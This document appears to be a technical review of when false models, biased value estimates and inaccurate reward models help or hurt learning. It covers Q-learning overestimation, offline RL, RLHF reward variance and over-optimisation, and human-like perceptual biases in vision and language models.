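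This transition is false, because no agent can be half in each of four corridors, but it is better than a true one when the number of updates is limited. The false model makes up for an inefficient way of storing values, so its advantage disappears if the agent uses one weight for all four corridors, which lets a single true transition update them all. The advantage also disappears if the agent can make enough updates.

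### SynthDyna

The theorem shows that such models exist but not how to find them. Saleh and colleagues built an algorithm, SynthDyna, that learns one. A small neural network takes random numbers as input and outputs invented transitions. Its training has four steps:

1. Take a real transition from memory, along with the value weights the agent had at the time.
2. Update those weights several times with invented transitions.
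3. Measure how well the updated weights predict the value in the real transition.
4. Adjust the network so that its invented transitions will lead to a smaller error.

This procedure does not require the invented transitions to resemble real ones. The third step computes the prediction target with the old weights, so the network cannot reduce the error by changing the target.

Saleh and colleagues tested SynthDyna in a "windy hallway", a grid with three rows and six columns. The agent starts in the middle of the first column, and at each step the wind carries it one column to the right and, at random, up or down where there is room. An episode ends in the last column. For the first 300 episodes, the reward is 1 for ending in the top row and 0 otherwise. For the next 300, it is −1 for ending in the bottom row and 0 otherwise. The rewards keep alternating every 300 episodes for 15,000 episodes,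 and nothing the agent observes indicates which rule applies. The researchers ran each algorithm 30 times and compared its value estimates with the true values.

SynthDyna had the lowest average error over the last 600 episodes. The second-best algorithm replayed only real transitions that stay valid after a switch, which are those that do not end an episode. The difference between the two was statistically significant. An algorithm with no model came third. An algorithm that replayed all past transitions did worst, because half of them came from the other reward rule.

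That second algorithm comes closest to a repair test, because it replaces invented transitions with true ones. But its transitions cover only the agent's movement through the hallway and omit the final steps, where all the rewards are. Saleh and colleagues did not test a model that used the correct reward rule and could generate every transition correctly, so although SynthDyna beat an accurate but partial model, it might not beat a complete one.

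The result supports only a narrow conclusion about planning. The agent never chooses an action, so the experiment measures how fast its value estimates improve but doesn't measure the quality of its decisions. SynthDyna's network also trained through the same switch almost 50 times, so its invented transitions may be of little use after a different kind of change. The grid has only 18 cells, and in a larger environment, learning to invent useful transitions might take more experience than it saves.

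### Optimistic models

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy together, using a single objective that never exceeds the logarithm of the expected reward. Raising this objective therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the policy's real performance. The model that maximises it is optimistic, because it gives each course of events $\tau$ a probability proportional to $p(\tau)R(\tau)$, where $p(\tau)$ is the true probability of $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward it earns.

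For example, if an action is equally likely to earn 3 or 1, the ideal model puts the chances at 75% and 25%, so it predicts an average of 2.5 when the true average is 2. To keep this from misleading the policy, the method also changes the rewards. It takes the logarithm of each reward and adds the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. The better outcome then scores $\log 3 + \log(0.5/0.75) = \log 2$, and the worse one scores $\log 1 + \log(0.5/0.25) = \log 2$. Both scores equal the logarithm of the true average, so the changed rewards cancel the model's optimism. In practice, the true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from the model's.

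In a 10-by-10 grid where random slips moved the agent off course, this method learned to reach the goal faster than Q-learning, a standard algorithm, did with a perfect model. The optimistic model made slips towards the goal more likely than they really were. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this optimism sped up learning, which is plausible because an agent that reaches the goal more often in its model has more successes to learn from.

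However, the two methods differed in their rewards as well as their models. The experiment did not include a repair test, which would restore the true slip probabilities and keep the rest of the new method. An earlier method called VMBPO also learns an optimistic model but treats rewards differently. It learned more slowly than the new method, so optimism alone was not enough to match the new method's speed.

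For simulated robots, Eysenbach and colleagues kept the new way of training the model but trained the policy on ordinary rewards, because the extra term discouraged exploration. Some of the resulting models were visibly false. In one, a puck slid towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. In another, a running body was more likely to stay upright after tripping than it really was.

This version performed about as well as a leading method with likelihood-trained models on three running and walking tasks, and better on four robotic hand tasks. But both methods used learned models, so the comparison cannot show that a false model beats a true one. Eysenbach and colleagues think their method did better on the robotic hand tasks because its model was probably more accurate.

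## Can biased estimates of value and reward improve learning?

An error in estimated value can help a learner by changing which options it tries. Suppose a new employee has lunch every day at whichever of two cafés they rate higher. They know the first is worth 6 points out of 10. The second is worth 7, but they have never been there. If they guess 5, they will keep going to the first café and never find out that the second is better. If they guess 9, they will go to the second, and a few lunches will bring their rating down to 7. Both guesses are off by 2 points, but only the high one leads to the experience that corrects it.

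The high guess is still no better than the truth, because a guess of 7 would also have sent the employee to the second café. Optimism helps only someone who doesn't know the right value. Optimism about a café worth 3 would also lead to some bad lunches before the rating came down.

### Why Q-learning overestimates

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. It stands for the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. When an action earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate a small step towards the target

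$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum makes this target too high on average. Suppose two actions in $s'$ are both worth 0, and their estimates $X$ and $Y$ have independent standard normal errors (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is right on average. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(X,Y) = \frac{X+Y}{2} + \frac{|X-Y|}{2}.$$

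The first part averages 0. The difference $X - Y$ is normal with variance 2, and a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average size of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Therefore

$$E[\max(X,Y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2/\pi} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56,$$

although the correct value is 0. The action with the highest estimate tends to be one with a lucky error.

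The bias usually grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) shows that if the errors are uniform between −1 and 1 and there are $m$ equally good actions, the bias is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.78 for eight. Each target also contains earlier estimates, so the bias spreads from state to state. It wouldn't affect the agent's choices if it raised every value equally, because the agent only compares values, but in practice it raises some values more than others.

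Double Q-learning trains two sets of value estimates on different experience, using one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example, a chance overestimate in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the average estimate is 0. If the actions differ in true value, the first set will sometimes favor a worse one, so the target is too low on average.

Van Hasselt and colleagues applied this idea to DQN, a neural network that learns Atari games from the screen. DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games they tested. When they changed the target and kept the other settings, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. In two games with extreme overestimates, DQN's scores dropped as the overestimates began. The bias was therefore mostly harmful, but some games had lower scores with the new target, such as Centipede,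 which fell from 63% to 21%.

### When overestimation helps

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, argue that the effect of bias depends on where the uncertainty lies. Researchers can adjust the bias in their algorithm by changing $N$, the number of estimates it keeps of each action's value. The algorithm takes the lowest estimate for each action and uses the highest of these minimums in the target. Setting $N = 1$ gives ordinary Q-learning. For eight equally good actions with uniform errors between −1 and 1, their formula gives a bias of 0.78 with one estimate, 0.40 with two, −0.06 with four and −0.44 with eight, before discounting.

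They tested it in a tiny environment. From the starting state, going right ended the episode with a reward of 0. Going left led to a second state with eight actions, each of which ended the episode with a random reward within 1 of some mean. In one version the mean was +0.1, so left was better, and in the other it was −0.1, so right was better. (These means are from the caption to the results. The text gives them as +1 and −1.) The agents acted at random 10% of the time, and the results were averaged over 5,000 runs.

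When the uncertain region was valuable, Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Maxmin Q-learning with two to eight estimates moved towards it more slowly, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the uncertain region was not worth visiting, every algorithm found the best policy. Double Q-learning was the fastest, followed by the Maxmin versions with more estimates.

Exploration can explain this, because an agent that underestimates the left side rarely goes there and so gets little of the experience that would correct the estimate. But overestimation pushes the agent left in both versions, so the agent would do well in the first and badly in the second even if it learned nothing from the extra visits. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use biased values to guide exploration and unbiased ones to choose the final policy. An agent with the true values would choose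 correctly in both versions.

The follow-up, *Balanced Q-learning* by Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021), adjusts the bias during training. Its target mixes the best and worst actions in the next state:

$$r + \gamma\big[\beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + (1-\beta)\min_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The weight $\beta$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary Q-learning. It rises when the target is above the current estimate and falls when the target is below it. In the same environment, with 500 trials per version, Balanced Q-learning did about as well as Q-learning when left was better. When right was better, it corrected its early preference for left within a few hundred episodes, while Q-learning took about 4,000. Balanced Q-learning also had the highest average reward in seven of eight benchmark tasks, though its lead was tiny in two of them.

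Balanced Q-learning can settle on a policy that is too cautious because its target includes the value of the worst action. Karimpanal and colleagues show this in a grid where each step carries a penalty of 1 and falling off a cliff carries a penalty of 100. Q-learning follows the shortest path, along the cliff's edge, while Balanced Q-learning stays farther away. Keeping that distance makes sense during training, when one move in ten is random, but once the random moves stop, it only makes the route longer.

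Blackjack gives similar but weaker evidence. In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) found that Double Q-learning underestimated the value of its starting hands by 0.080 and played too defensively, keeping its hand when it should have drawn a card. Two tuned versions of Q-learning overestimated by about 0.03 and earned more. But another algorithm, with a bias of only −0.001, also did worse than the tuned versions, so average bias cannot fully explain the difference.

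### Pessimism about untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's past treatments. The agent cannot try an action and find that it is worse than estimated, so it no longer corrects its overestimates. Training makes this worse because it favors the actions with the highest estimates, and estimates are usually least accurate for actions that are rare in the records.

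Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately lowers these estimates. It adds a penalty that pushes down the values of actions the new policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the records. For a single decision, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right),$$

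where $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward for action $a$ in the records, $\pi_\beta(a)$ is how often the action appears there, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 90% of patients, with an average result of 5, and drug B to 10%, with an average result of 6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the penalty for always giving A is 0.02, which lowers its score to 4.98. The penalty for always giving B is 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8, which lowers its score to 4.2, so the agent chooses A. This choice is right if B's true average result is 4 and the few patients who received it were lucky, but wrong if its true average is 6.

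Kumar and colleagues prove that with a strong enough penalty, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. With more records, a smaller penalty is enough. The bias is a safety margin against uncertainty. In their experiments, the method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods, especially when the records came from several policies.

The penalty can also keep an agent too close to bad behaviour in its data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour in two simulated walking tasks and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data grew. The expert's actions are rare in such a mixture, so the penalty falls heavily on them. Part of the drop may also come from having fewer expert records to learn from.

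### Reward models and the strength of the training signal

Errors in the reward can also change how fast a system learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

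Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. In the simplest case, the usual training method, called policy gradient, pushes an answer $y$ up or down by

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its score, and $V$ is the language model's average score. Suppose the language model writes answers A and B 49.5% of the time each and answer C 1% of the time, and A is really the best and C the worst. An accurate reward model scores them 1, 0.9 and −1. An inaccurate one scores them 1, −1 and 0, which wrongly puts C above B. Yet the inaccurate model pushes A ahead of B 20 times as fast, because its scores for them differ by 2 instead of 0.1.

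In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary among the answers a language model currently tends to write. They prove that as the variance shrinks, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10, however accurate the reward model is.

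They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion adjustable numbers. A strong reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. They trained five weaker reward models, changing how many of the training answers came from Pythia itself. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, so the variance reflects how well a reward model separates Pythia's answers. These are the values for five of the seven rewards:

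| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For about the first two passes through the data, training on an inaccurate reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers.

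The negative correlation comes largely from the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to learn from. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects in those models.

The inaccurate scores were useful in early training by the repair test, because replacing them with true ones slowed progress. But the benefit came from the wider spacing of the scores, which doesn't require ranking anything wrongly. The benefit also depends on the training method. With best-of-$n$ sampling, where a system instead writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

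In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of the language model T5 to answer ambiguous factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks, moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did.

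This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The judges of the final answers were also reward models, with accuracies of only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, so a language model could have scored well by matching the judges' mistakes. The reward models also differed in how long they had been trained, which may have affected more than just their accuracy. Variation in the rewards doesn't explain all the results either, because the best reward model gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less varied ones for factuality.

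### Helpful and harmful reward errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) make the clearest case for useful reward errors. They show that a language model can get stuck on a mediocre answer if that answer is much more likely than the best one. In their simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1.

Suppose the language model starts with probabilities of 1% for the best answer, 20% for the mediocre one and 79% for the rest. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, almost 18 times as much. Soon the language model writes the mediocre answer nearly every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8 and the best answer is very rare, so its push is almost zero.

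Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1. The average becomes −0.98, so the push is 0.020 for the best answer and −0.004 for the mediocre one, and training moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. In the proof, they treat the answers as unrelated. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning to write it does not necessarily delay learning to write the best one.

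They also identify errors that make little difference, such as a wrong score for an answer the language model almost never writes, or for an answer that isn't the best, if the wrong score is below the model's average. Overrating a bad answer is harmful. If its score is the highest, training moves the model toward that answer, and even a middling score can delay learning for a long time.

The mediocre answer's false score passes the repair test for a useful error, because restoring the true score of 0.8 slows training. But the error is useful only because policy gradient gives rare answers so little weight. It is also risky, because real training learns from a limited sample of answers. If the best answer never appears in that sample, the false score trains the language model away from an answer worth 0.8, with no benefit.

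Shang and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work, though there were exceptions in which only half points worked. The all-or-nothing reward is a useful error if satisfying one constraint is worth half as much as satisfying both. If only a complete answer has any value, the half points are the error, and a harmful one.

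They also tried to predict which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most. They adjusted the usual accuracy score to ignore wrong rankings in which the rejected answers still scored below the language model's average. The adjusted score usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Over-optimising a flawed reward

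Errors that speed up early training can do damage later. Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest favours answers the model overrates, just as taking the maximum in Q-learning favours overestimated actions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the result by treating a large reward model's scores as the true ones and training smaller models on its choices as imperfect copies. As they optimised a language model's answers against a copy, the true score first rose and then fell.

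They describe how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The true score follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n\text{ sampling}, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $\alpha/\beta$, so going twice as far as the best distance cancels the whole gain. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores.

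Random errors alone would not cause the fall. If a reward model's errors are normally distributed, independent of quality and as variable as quality itself, then quality keeps rising, by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be of some other kind. The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train language models directly on people's preferences.

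More comparisons let training go further before it backfires, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. In their experiments, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase would raise it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow in line with $\log M$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

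The evidence in favour of less accurate reward models comes mostly from the part of training before this reversal. Chen and colleagues stopped training when the language model had moved too far from its starting point. Razin and colleagues found that when they trained for longer on an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell.

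Neither a reward model's accuracy nor a rising reward score reliably predicts the reversal. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks by using each to train the language model Qwen3-8B. Reward scores rose steadily in both cases. Qwen3-8B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions with one reward model, but its average result on those tests collapsed with the other.

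## Do neural networks acquire human-like perceptual distortions, and do they use them?

Human perception makes systematic errors. Faint objects seem to move more slowly than they do, and two patches of the same colour look different against different backgrounds. Researchers have found similar distortions in neural networks that nobody trained to imitate people. Many vision scientists see the human errors as side effects of good solutions to hard problems. The distortions might help networks too, but a network may also contain a distortion without using it.

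### Why limited codes are often logarithmic

The smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of what they compare. Someone who can barely tell 100 grams from 120 can barely tell 1,000 grams from 1,200. Psychologists call this Weber's law, and the proportion, here 0.2, is the Weber fraction.

The theory of efficient coding explains the law as the best use of limited capacity. Suppose a code has 30 levels for magnitudes between 1 and 1,000. It carries the most information if every level occurs equally often, so the levels should lie close together where magnitudes are common. If $p(s)$ is the probability density of magnitude $s$, and $n(s)$ is the number of levels up to $s$, then

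$$\frac{dn}{ds} = 30\,p(s).$$

Suppose small magnitudes are common in proportion to $1/s$. Then $p(s) = 1/(s \ln 1000)$, and adding up the levels from 1 to $s$ gives

$$n(s) = \frac{30 \ln s}{\ln 1000} = 10 \log_{10} s.$$

The code is logarithmic, with ten levels each for magnitudes from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. Neighbouring levels differ by about 23% of the magnitude, so the smallest difference the code can represent is proportional to the magnitude, which is Weber's law.

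Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, give the rule for any feature $\theta$:

$$\sqrt{J(\theta)} \propto p(\theta), \qquad D(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{J(\theta)}}.$$

Here $J$, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the code distinguishes values near $\theta$, and $D$ is the smallest noticeable difference. Common values should therefore be the easiest to tell apart. For example, horizontal and vertical edges are more common than diagonal ones, and people notice smaller rotations in horizontal and vertical lines than in diagonal ones.

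Like the logarithmic scale for distances, such a code is not false in itself, but noise inside it can lead to errors.

### Attraction and repulsion

An illusion can be the best available guess. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) modelled an observer who assumes that motion measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast. The model's guesses reproduced a wide variety of human illusions.

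Suppose speeds to the left and right are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 16. The best guess of the true speed is the measured speed times $16/(16 + \sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the measured speed is 10 and the object is easy to see, with a noise variance of 1, the guess is about 9.4. If the object is faint, with a noise variance of 16, the guess is 5, so the object seems slower.

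This is the same shrinkage that made noisy instrument readings more accurate. For faint objects, it cuts the average squared error from 16 to 8. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review, likewise notes that the model of Weiss and his co-authors does better on natural scenes, on average, than one with no expectation of slowness.

Percepts can also shift away from common values. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained this by distinguishing noise in the stimulus from noise inside the code. For example, suppose small magnitudes are the most common and the logarithmic code stores 100 as 2. If internal noise turns the 2 into 1.7 half the time and 2.3 the other half, the resulting codes stand for about 50 and 200, which average 125. The noise is symmetrical in the code, but it pushes the average estimate up, away from the common small magnitudes.

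Jeon and his co-authors produced both effects with a single trained network. Its encoder reduces a small image of blurred stripes to five numbers, and its generator turns five numbers back into an image. A discriminator learns to tell real images paired with their five numbers from generated images paired with theirs, while the encoder and generator learn to make the two kinds of pairs indistinguishable. In the 20,000 training images, the stripes' orientations clustered around horizontal and vertical, and the amount of noise varied.

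When an image was clear, the network reconstructed the stripes at close to their true orientation. As image noise increased, the reconstructed stripes turned towards horizontal or vertical. The encoder was also most precise at these orientations, as efficient coding predicts. To produce repulsion, Jeon and colleagues added noise to the five numbers and averaged the resulting orientations. The average shifted away from horizontal and vertical, and more noise made the shift larger. The network had therefore learned the uneven code that makes repulsion possible, but the researchers added the noise that caused it. They compared their results with human perception only qualitatively.

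### Where the biases come from

A network can develop the same uneven sensitivity without the limited capacity that efficient coding assumes. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied three networks trained to recognise objects in photographs, measuring how much their activations changed when a striped patch rotated slightly. All three were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, as people are, while untrained versions did not show this pattern.

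Training on photographs rotated by 45 degrees made networks more sensitive to diagonals, but they kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontals and verticals. Part of the bias therefore came from the networks' design, such as the rectangular grid on which some of them combine neighbouring pixels. The result for colour was clearer, because shifting every hue in the training images by 90 degrees on the colour wheel shifted the network's sensitivity to hues to match.

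Their explanation is that gradient descent, the standard training method, learns common features first. Suppose a network has to copy each feature of an image by multiplying it by a weight. The right weight is 1, and training starts from 0. For a feature with variance $\lambda$, gradient descent on the squared error gives the weight

$$w(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

after training time $t$. At time 0.5, a feature with a variance of 4 has a weight of 0.86, and one with a variance of 1 has a weight of 0.39. By time 5, both weights are above 0.99. The network has room for both features, so the uneven sensitivity is only a sign of unfinished learning. Benjamin and his co-authors derive a similar pattern for networks with several layers but no nonlinear steps, and caution that ordinary networks are more complicated.

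They also tested whether networks become more sensitive to common features only because these are more useful. They trained a small network to classify the orientation of stripes, and put more random errors into the labels for common orientations so that the data held equal information about every orientation. The network still became more sensitive to the common ones, so frequency has an effect of its own. Usefulness also matters, since the network does not learn a feature that carries no information about the labels.

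A bias may also have a cause other than the obvious one. Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained a network to identify the speed and direction of moving pieces of photographs. The network judged low-contrast patterns to be slower, as people do, even though every speed was equally common in training. The bias therefore did not come from slow motion being more common in the training data.

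Neural networks trained on moving photographs judge low-contrast patterns to be slower because neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similar. A slowly moving image therefore changes little from frame to frame, which lowers its contrast over space and time and makes low contrast evidence of slow motion. When Rideaux and Welchman reversed this relationship in the training images, new networks judged low-contrast patterns to be faster. Networks trained mostly on slow motion and networks trained mostly on fast motion both still judged these patterns to be slower.

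An experiment with eight people gave a similar result. Lower contrast made patterns look slower, but varying a pattern's speed had no clear effect on how fast it looked, although it made people's judgements less certain. This counts against Weiss and colleagues' explanation that people see low-contrast patterns as slower because they expect slow motion, since that expectation should matter more whenever people are less certain. Seeing low-contrast patterns as slower could still be a good guess, because contrast carries information about speed.

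Some apparent resemblances to human perception may come from how researchers set up a test. Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, found that an image network estimated the angles of lines most accurately when the lines were horizontal (180 degrees). But the network answered on a scale from −1 to 1, on which 180 degrees was 0. A network that answered near the middle of the scale when unsure would show the same pattern without being especially sensitive to horizontal lines.

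Other resemblances are harder to dismiss. A face looks grotesque when its eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but people barely notice the change if the whole photograph is upside down too. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 image and video generators for this "Thatcher effect". The test added noise to original and altered photographs and measured how well each generator predicted the clean image or the noise. Altering the eyes and mouth increased the errors much more in upright faces than in inverted ones. Across individual faces, the increase correlated with how unnatural people found the change, with a correlation of up to 0.84. For altered shadows, reflections and lighting, the highest correlation was 0.64.

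These errors come from the predictions that generators use to make images, so the bias is not confined to a hidden layer. But the experiment doesn't show whether a generator that detected altered features equally well in upright and inverted faces would make worse images. A bias can be a by-product of useful learning that has no effect on performance, or other parts of the network can come to rely on it. To find out which, researchers have to change the network's internal states and test whether its performance changes.

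### Magnitudes in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, studied how two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, represent magnitudes. Cacioli gave the models sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres, then used representational similarity analysis to compare differences between the models' activations with differences between the magnitudes.

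A logarithmic scale fitted the activations better than a linear one in all 96 combinations of the two models, three kinds of magnitude and 16 later layers, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.96. For durations, a power law, which compresses large values less strongly than a logarithm, fitted better still in nine of Llama's 16 later layers and four of Mistral's.

Earlier evidence was less consistent. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found that the spacing between numbers was compressed along the main direction in which activations varied, but not along the direction that best predicted the numbers. Some random strings of letters showed compression too. Cacioli's controls make it more likely that the pattern is related to magnitude. Nouns about as common as the numbers did not show it, and the numbers' logarithms explained 55–63% of the variation in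 the distances between activations, while their digit counts explained 8–15%.

Efficient coding only partly explains the pattern. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of whole numbers fell roughly as $1/s^{0.77}$. The best code for that distribution, by the earlier derivation, grows as $s^{0.23}$ and gives about half its levels to numbers from 100 to 1,000, while a logarithmic code gives them a third. The models' codes for numbers were practically logarithmic, with a fitted exponent of about 0.01. Cacioli considers the web's distribution close enough to $1/s$, and suggests that numbers may be compressed further because the activations also carry so much other information. Training models on text with different number frequencies would test this.

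The models' behavior did not always match their geometry. Cacioli asked them which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 5% bigger to 89.2% when it was three times as big. This gives a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio, even though its geometry was also logarithmic.

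Both models were at chance on durations and distances. Llama scored 47.9% on durations and 49.7% on distances, and Mistral scored 47.1% and 50.0%. A likely reason is that the questions mixed units. The activations for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not. The models may therefore be able to compare durations and distances but fail to convert the units.

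Cacioli then used activation patching, which changes selected activations during a run to test their effects. Cacioli used a linear probe to find a direction in the activations along which the logarithm of a number increased, and shifted the activations along it while the models compared quantities. Cacioli then measured how much the probability of the models' answers changed.

In Llama's fifth layer, the average change was 2.8 percentage points, 4.1 times the change from pushing in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The paper gives the change in layer 23 as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another, but only 1.1 fits that ratio, since the change for random directions was 0.9 points. The layers differed much less in Mistral, where the ratio was 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in the layer with the strongest pattern.

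The model may still use the magnitude information in layer 23, despite the small effect there. The probe had 4,096 dimensions to fit only 26 numbers, so it fitted them perfectly in every layer, and many other directions would have fitted them equally well. Cacioli confirmed that the chosen direction roughly matched the main direction of variation, but did not test alternatives. Intervening along one direction can also miss information that a layer spreads over several directions or uses nonlinearly.

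The larger effect in layer 5 suggests that Llama uses magnitude there, but not that compressing it helps. A repair test would space the numbers evenly, but even if this made Llama worse, the reason might be only that later layers had adapted to the compressed spacing.

### Illusions in denoising models

A denoising model learns to remove random noise from images. Many image generators start with pure noise and apply such a model repeatedly. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, tested six denoising models on 35 images. Each image contains two patches of the same colour that look different to people because of their surroundings.

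In the main model, which was trained on photographs of churches, the average difference between activations at the two patches in a middle layer was 0.66 times the standard deviation of that difference across images. The highest value for each of the six denoising models was between 0.57 and 0.98, compared with 0.21 to 0.49 for four networks trained to classify images.

Ranka and Chopra conclude that training to remove noise matters more than a network's design, but some of their results make this less certain. On images without added noise, the church model peaked at 0.47 and one of the classifiers at 0.44. One of five untrained copies of another denoising model reached 0.74, slightly more than the trained version's 0.71.

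It is also unclear whether the difference is an error. The patches have the same colour but different surroundings, so a part of the network that measures contrast with the background should respond to them differently. This would be an error only if the network used that response to measure the patch's own colour.

To test whether the signal had any effect inside the church model, the researchers switched off the 140 channels in one layer that responded most differently to the two patches. A channel is a part of a layer that detects the same feature everywhere in the image. Switching off these channels reduced the difference between the patches in a later layer by 43.8%. Switching off 140 random channels reduced it by an average of 4.7% over 500 repetitions.

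The 43.8% reduction is probably too high, because the researchers chose the channels using the same 35 images on which they tested them. When they chose the channels using 34 images and tested them on the one left out, the median reduction was 21.8%. When they left out a fifth of the images at a time, it was 8.7%. The channels seem to affect later processing, but 35 images are too few to estimate how strongly.

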